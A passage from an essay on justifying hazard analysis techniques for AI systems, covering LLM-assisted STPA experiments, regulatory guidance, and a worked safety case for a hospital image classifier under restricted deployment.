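Every count of unsafe control actions in the table is a multiple of four. The tool creates four slots for each control action, so the researchers probably counted slots, including those that the model marked as not applicable. That would also explain why there are fewer constraints than unsafe control actions. If so, GPT-4o put only 12 control actions in its control structure, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 put in 62. The difference in thoroughness arose mainly when the models built the control structure, a step where the tool does not enforce completeness. The tool can make a model consider every control action in the structure four times, but if the model leaves out the people who label the training data, the tool creates no slots for their mistakes.

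Counting filled slots can also overstate how much a model has analysed. During the tests on conventional systems, eight of DeepSeek-V3's responses broke off partway through. The tool recorded them as "not applicable" and logged the problem. That is better than crashing or hiding the failure, but anyone who counted filled slots without reading the log would mistake the incomplete responses for finished analysis.

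When the researchers reran four of the models on the three conventional systems with different random seeds, the number of unsafe control actions usually changed little. For the AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed exactly 128 in every run. Repeating a run like that doesn't show what is missing, because a model that misses a hazard for the same reason each time will miss it in every run. Capture-recapture would be badly misleading here. From two identical lists of 128 entries, it would estimate a total of 128 with none missing, even though Claude Sonnet 4 listed nearly twice as many for the same system.

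Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that a repeatable analysis isn't necessarily a complete one. Tetteh and colleagues varied the principles in the instructions for a pair of GPT-4o models, and ran each version three times on the AI tool. With no principles, the models produced an average of 143 unsafe control actions, with a standard deviation of 26. With the full set, they produced an average of 97, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The full set gave the most repeatable counts but the shortest lists. It was also the least consistent in which principles it covered from one run to the next, even though the number of actions barely changed. The researchers think the full instructions may focus the analysis. That could be true, but the counts can't show whether the missing entries were unimportant.

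A longer list isn't proof of completeness either. The researchers wrote three descriptions of the same AI tool, with the same components but different amounts of detail. The analysis found 60 unsafe control actions from the 66-word version, 48 from the 227-word version and 80 from the 490-word version, even though the tool's hazards hadn't changed.

The eight governance principles come closer to a test with known answers. A stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight between them, both for this tool and for a code-review assistant whose description did not mention logging, version control or hidden malicious instructions. However, the models had seen the answers, because their instructions included the eight principles. Analyses of the braking system with the same instructions contained almost none of the principles, so the models didn't simply repeat them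 everywhere. The weaker pair also found an average of 4.7 principles without the instructions, compared with 3 with them. Even so, a proper test would keep the answers out of the instructions and take them from incidents or independent experts instead of the researchers' own analysis.

Tetteh and colleagues also gave the tool 20 trick requests designed to make it behave badly, such as by inventing a safety standard or expressing too much confidence. Adding 21 detailed rules for good analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. This is strong evidence that the rules improve the tool's behavior, but a tool that cites only real standards can still overlook a serious hazard. The researchers had no baseline from human experts, and they describe the tool as an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it.

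Language models make the five tests much cheaper. The whole project cost tens of dollars in model use, so a developer could replay hundreds of incidents or compare many versions of a prompt for less than the cost of one HAZOP meeting. However, the models' lists have to be compared carefully. When the researchers matched them by identification number, the models seemed to disagree completely, even where they had used different names for the same controller. Comparing the words worked better, but comparing meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement.

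In a replay test, a language model may have read about a famous accident during training, so the tester should use incidents that became public after the model's training data ends and block the model's access to the web. Even then, a good result would apply only to that model with those instructions. It wouldn't show that a human team using the same technique, or the same model after an update, would do as well.

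## How can a safety case justify a technique that has no track record?

A developer who has reviewed and tested a technique still has to persuade an assessor that it was good enough for the system. Guidance documents usually tell developers to choose a suitable technique but rarely describe what evidence would show that it is suitable.

### What guidance and regulators ask for

The clearest requirement is in the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, revised in July 2026, in which Hawkins and colleagues require the developer's safety analysis report to include "a justification for the sufficiency of the analysis approach used". The justification has to cover whether the approach suits the level of design under analysis and whether any changes to existing techniques are appropriate. A team that adds the guide word "intermittent" to HAZOP, as the guidance suggests, would have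 to defend the addition. But the requirement doesn't specify what evidence is enough, so a developer could try to satisfy it with a paragraph about HAZOP's long history.

The same guidance is less demanding about how developers analyse operation outside the conditions a system was designed for. Hawkins and colleagues name HAZOP, STPA and FRAM as possible techniques. They ask the developer to document the limitations of the analysis, but not to provide evidence that the chosen technique works.

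AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, starts after the hazard analysis. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, assume that the system safety process has already identified the right safety requirements. In their example, a car's stop-sign detector must find signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, and must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent. If the analysts had not thought of false detections, there would be no limit on them. The developer could then follow every step of AMLAS and still produce a car that brakes because it mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues say that a separate confidence argument may be appropriate for inputs such as these requirements, but they leave it out of their pattern.

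Bloomfield and colleagues count UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, among the standards that set high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. Under such a standard, the developer has to choose the technique and defend the choice. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) includes two newer documents in its overview of standards, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements, so a developer can't cite compliance with it instead of making an argument.

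Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to confirm that "appropriate fault identification techniques have been employed". It lists HAZOP, FMEA, checklists and walking around the plant among the common techniques, and says a licensee may need more than one. Inspectors cannot repeat the whole analysis, so they sample the process, the people, the documents and the resulting list of faults. For nuclear power plants, designers and regulators have built up lists of faults over decades. Inspectors should still ask why a list suits the particular design, including any novel features. Here they mainly seek justification for the list, not for the technique that produced it.

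ONR also expects most licensees to apply fault analysis methods that they have already benchmarked against good practice, but with AI there is little to benchmark against. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a joint project with industry on two uses of AI to analyse images. It mentions a possible lack of consensus on how to assure AI and only limited examples of its use in operation. The project found no fundamental conflict between the proposed uses and existing regulation, but its findings are not a formal regulatory position. In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for ONR, Adelard similarly concluded that the regulator's principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and more rationale for AI.

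Adelard, the consultancy behind Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, wrote its 2026 report as research for ONR. The report recommends modelling a system from several viewpoints, applying guide words to each model, and setting criteria for whether the analysis covers enough of the known AI "pathologies", its word for unwanted behaviour such as data drift. But it leaves a broad collection of pathologies and guide words to future research, so a developer who wants to use such criteria now will first have to compile much of that collection.

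### An argument for the hospital's classifier

For the hospital's image classifier, the claim could be that the adapted HAZOP, combined with STPA of the clinician's role, finds enough of the hazards for the hospital to decide whether the classifier may advise clinicians. The claim is specific to those techniques, that system and that decision, so it would not support letting the classifier start treatment on its own.

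A critical review supports the claim by showing which known failures the prompts could help analysts find, and the developer can then fix any gaps it identifies. Tests show whether analysts do find such failures. If the hospital's team finds 17 of 20 planted flaws, the detection rate is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 64 to 95 per cent. This is useful evidence, but only about the kinds of flaw the testers thought to plant.

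STPA adds hazards that HAZOP's prompts don't lead to, although it is hard to predict how many. If HAZOP misses 20 per cent of the hazards and STPA misses 30 per cent, the two together miss 6 per cent if their omissions are independent. If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same bounds for pairs of safeguards that nobody has shown to be independent. The developer should therefore report what STPA added. If it found four new hazards that matter, the combined list is better but HAZOP on its own looks worse, so the claim has to name both techniques.

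The test results carry over to the real analysis only if the analysts are competent. A score from an expert team at a university is weak evidence of how well a hospital supplier's engineers will perform, so the team that will analyse the classifier should take the planted-flaw test itself. Qualifications are not enough, because a radiologist with a good record of recognizing disease may still not speak up in a HAZOP meeting when an engineer misunderstands how the clinic works.

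These four kinds of support are not independent, because the reviewers, testers and analysts may share a blind spot. An illustration shows how much this matters. An assessor starts out 50 per cent confident that the combination of techniques is adequate. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is inadequate in a way the reviewers and testers could recognize, and a 10 per cent chance that it misses a kind of hazard none of them has heard of. An adequate combination has a 90 per cent chance of passing the review and the same chance of passing the test. A recognizably inadequate one has a 20 per cent chance with the review and 30 per cent with the test. One with the unknown gap passes as often as an adequate one, since nobody is looking for the gap. If the combination passes both, and the two results are otherwise independent, her confidence should be

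0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.79

If the whole 50 per cent chance of inadequacy came from the recognizable kind, the answer would be 93 per cent. More reviews and tests by people with the same knowledge would help only slightly, because they could never raise her confidence above 83 per cent (0.5/0.6). To raise it further, she needs evidence from elsewhere, such as incident reports from other hospitals or exploratory testing by people with a different background.

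### Doubts and answers

Bloomfield and colleagues list ten defeaters for a hazard analysis, with possible answers to each. The table applies these ten to the classifier and adds three about the technique.

| Doubt | Answer for the classifier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible controls exist | The clinician's own reading guards against wrong results; the hospital rules out any use without a control | Answered for advice only |
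| Hazards vary with deployment | The analysis covers one hospital and its present scanners | Answered by restriction |
| Tolerable risk is lower than usual or hard to assess | Clinicians and patient representatives agree on limits before testing | Reduced |
| It is hard to identify who is involved | The workflow map includes labellers, radiographers and IT staff | Answered |
| Simulation tools are unreliable | Testers use stored scans with confirmed diagnoses | Reduced |
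| Competent people are hard to find | The team trains together and takes the planted-flaw test | Reduced |
| Causes are difficult to identify | Specialists examine the labelling and compare errors between scanners | Open for causes inside the network |
| The likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify | The team assumes the worst case; a limited trial provides data | Open |
| Completeness is difficult to justify | Review, tests and STPA | Open |
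| Controls introduce new failures | STPA covers over-reliance and delays caused by extra readings | Reduced |
| Added: the prompts do not lead to some kinds of hazard | The review checks them against known failures | Open for unknown failures |
| Added: everyone involved has the same blind spot | Outside incident reports; testers who have not seen the hazard list | Open |
| Added: a model update has made the evidence out of date | Expiry dates and set triggers for repeating the analysis | Reduced |

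None of the original ten doubts is about whether the technique itself is any good. Bloomfield and colleagues answer five of them partly by relying on competent people, but another of the ten is that such people are hard to find. A weak team would therefore undermine several answers at once. They answer four partly by limiting deployment, so doubts about an analysis often lead to limits on what the system may do.

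Bloomfield and colleagues accept that an answer may reduce a doubt without removing it. They compare this with the existing practice of recording which requirements a system does not meet and why that is acceptable. The developer must explain any resulting limits clearly to whoever is responsible for the risk and tell users about them, for instance through training.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an AI company's argument that its model could not successfully pursue hidden goals. It sets the stricter rule that developers should quantify the risk each unresolved defeater leaves and justify accepting it. Without that, the safety case "cannot support a deployment decision". The risk from hazards that nobody has thought of is hard to estimate reliably, but the hospital can arrange the deployment so that some of those hazards could do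 only limited harm.

### Limiting what an unlisted hazard can do

Srivastava proposes a "Restrict" decision for systems with incomplete evidence, which allows them to operate only within stated limits on scope, exposure, duration and population. If an unresolved claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, the developer must also name a safeguard outside the model that stops the harm from reaching people, and provide evidence that it works. Using the classifier for only 5 per cent of patients would reduce the number at risk, but it would not protect those patients.

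The safeguard could be a clinician who reads each scan and records a decision before seeing the classifier's result. The classifier's only effect would then be to make the clinician look again at an All-Clear. Adelard describes a similar arrangement, in which AI alerts an operator to a disagreement and the operator still makes the final decision.

Suppose that, of 100 patients who need treatment, the clinician working alone would miss five and the classifier would miss ten. If their mistakes are independent and a second look always corrects the error, the number of missed patients falls to 0.5 on average. In the worst case, the classifier misses the same five patients as the clinician and the number stays at five. An unlisted fault in the network can therefore remove the benefit without causing more missed disease than before. Unnecessary second looks could still lead to unnecessary treatment,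 so the hospital should count those cases too.

This protection depends on the clinician reading scans as carefully as before. If the clinician's miss rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the worst case rises with it. Adelard warns that operators may come to rely on an AI checker, and Srivastava would credit human oversight only after someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. To check for this, the hospital could mix scans whose diagnoses are already known into the clinician's normal work, before and during the trial.

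The safeguard would not protect against some unlisted hazards. For example, a queue of scans waiting for a second look might delay an urgent one. ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate in early operation, until people understand an AI system's risks better. The hospital could keep a radiologist free to clear the queue during the first months, and let staff report anything surprising without first matching it to an entry in the hazard log.

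Checking a random sample of results is a poor way to find missed patients. If the hospital scans 10,000 patients and misses five of the 100 who need treatment, those five would be among roughly 9,900 All-Clears. Re-reading 5 per cent of the All-Clears would have a 23 per cent chance of including any of them. Comparing every All-Clear with the patient's later diagnoses would find more, but it could take years.

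Six months without a new unlisted hazard is also weak evidence. If such hazards come to light at a constant average rate, this result rules out only rates above about six a year, at 95 per cent confidence. The hospital should therefore not lift the restrictions just because the trial has reached its planned end.

### When to repeat the analysis

NOPSEMA (2022), Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, expects operators to repeat hazard identification after defined events, such as a modification, a major accident or a dangerous occurrence. The classifier needs more triggers because its hazards can change while the equipment stays the same. The hospital could repeat the affected parts of the analysis after retraining, a scanner update, a change in treatment guidelines or the discovery of any unlisted hazard. It could also set a numerical trigger, for example if the share of patients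 who need treatment falls below 0.5 per cent or rises above 2 per cent.

A change in the classifier's role should count as well. ONR concluded from a 2023 pilot that an AI system needs a hazard analysis for each potential mode of deployment. It also advised developers to assume, when they move a system to a new operation, that the existing training data is no longer adequate. Letting the classifier start treatment unaided would be a new mode of deployment, even if its software stayed the same.

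Someone also has to know which evidence each change affects. Srivastava's Evidence Validity Register, proposed in November 2026, is a record kept for this purpose. Each entry states which claim a piece of evidence supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the owner and the uncertainty. It also has a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. Finally, the entry names the components that the evidence depends on and how strongly. The default effects of a change are:

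| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant to the evidence | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

A person must confirm that evidence marked "review" still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it may support an existing authorization until a set deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever authorized the system must reconsider any authorization that relied on it. No authorization may outlast the expiry date of evidence it depends on.

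Srivastava designed the register for evidence about AI systems, but it could also hold evidence about hazard analysis techniques. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier with images from a new scanner, which is a major change to the model. An explanation of why the old network missed certain diseases depends critically on that network, so it becomes invalid. The HAZOP of the hospital's workflow depends less on the network, so the team would repeat only the parts that involve it. The team's score on flaws planted in design documents barely depends on the model and would need only a review. Evidence about a technique can therefore remain valid longer than evidence about the model, as long as the new system is of the same kind. If a language model that writes free-text advice replaced the classifier, all of this evidence would be in doubt.

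The register depends on people declaring the right dependencies, and they can overlook one just as analysts can overlook a hazard. As a partial remedy, Srivastava requires evidence with no declared dependencies to be retested after any change larger than a patch. The rules don't cover the combined effect of many patches, so each organization has to set its own limit. Someone must also decide how large each change is, and the hospital would do well to treat all retraining as major until tests show otherwise. Srivastava states that the register has no empirical validation so far.

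### What to record from now on

Restricted deployments can produce the evidence that new techniques lack, but only if hospitals record more than that they used HAZOP. Each record should list the guide words, what the diagram covered, who took part, how long they spent, and which version of the system they analysed. It should also include the dated hazard list, whether hazards discovered later were on it, the amount of testing, and the number of patients.

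Such records could become informative fairly quickly. If testing and early use reveal 15 hazards per project, ten projects reveal 150. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same project, these 150 hazards provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. If the teams had listed 90 per cent of the hazards, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval would be about 80 per cent. By contrast, the earlier calculation based on accidents required about 165 accident-free projects to favour a good technique over a poor one by a factor of ten.

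Hospitals would have to agree to share their results before seeing them, or the pool would contain mostly successes. They would also need to keep the guide words unchanged until they had completed ten projects, even if that delayed improvements.

### Is this unfair to new techniques?

An engineer could object that nobody required this much evidence for HAZOP. Industry relied on it for years without a measured detection rate, and few people have measured one since. Stricter rules for adapted techniques might encourage developers to use unmodified HAZOP, which has a long history but doesn't prompt analysts to consider outdated diagnoses, or to use no defined technique at all. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reported in 2025 that some leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic way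 of identifying hazards.

The objection is right about the history, but established industries seldom had to rely on a technique alone. A nuclear inspector can compare a new reactor's fault list with decades of earlier lists, and may notice a fault that the licensee's technique missed. The hospital has few comparable lists for neural networks, so it has to rely more on the technique.

The standard should also apply to techniques of any age. There is no more evidence that the unmodified HAZOP is adequate for neural networks than that the adapted version is, so a developer who chooses the unmodified one should have to run the same tests. If the adapted version finds more of the planted flaws, its short history is a poor reason to reject it. Techniques used on conventional systems should be tested too when a failure could kill people, because Suokas and Pyy estimated the validity of established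 techniques at only 0.55.

Cost is a more serious problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends matching the rigour of the work to how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well it could be controlled once it began. If the classifier can only prompt a second look at an All-Clear, a short review and one planted-flaw test may be enough. If the classifier can start treatment on its own, the hospital should want several teams, incidents from other hospitals and a long period of restricted use.

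Waiting for that evidence can also harm patients. If the classifier would catch half of the cases that clinicians miss, two or three of every 100 patients who need treatment go without it because the hospital waited. An assessor should consider those patients, but the estimated benefit comes from tests that may have left out the same hazards as the analysis.
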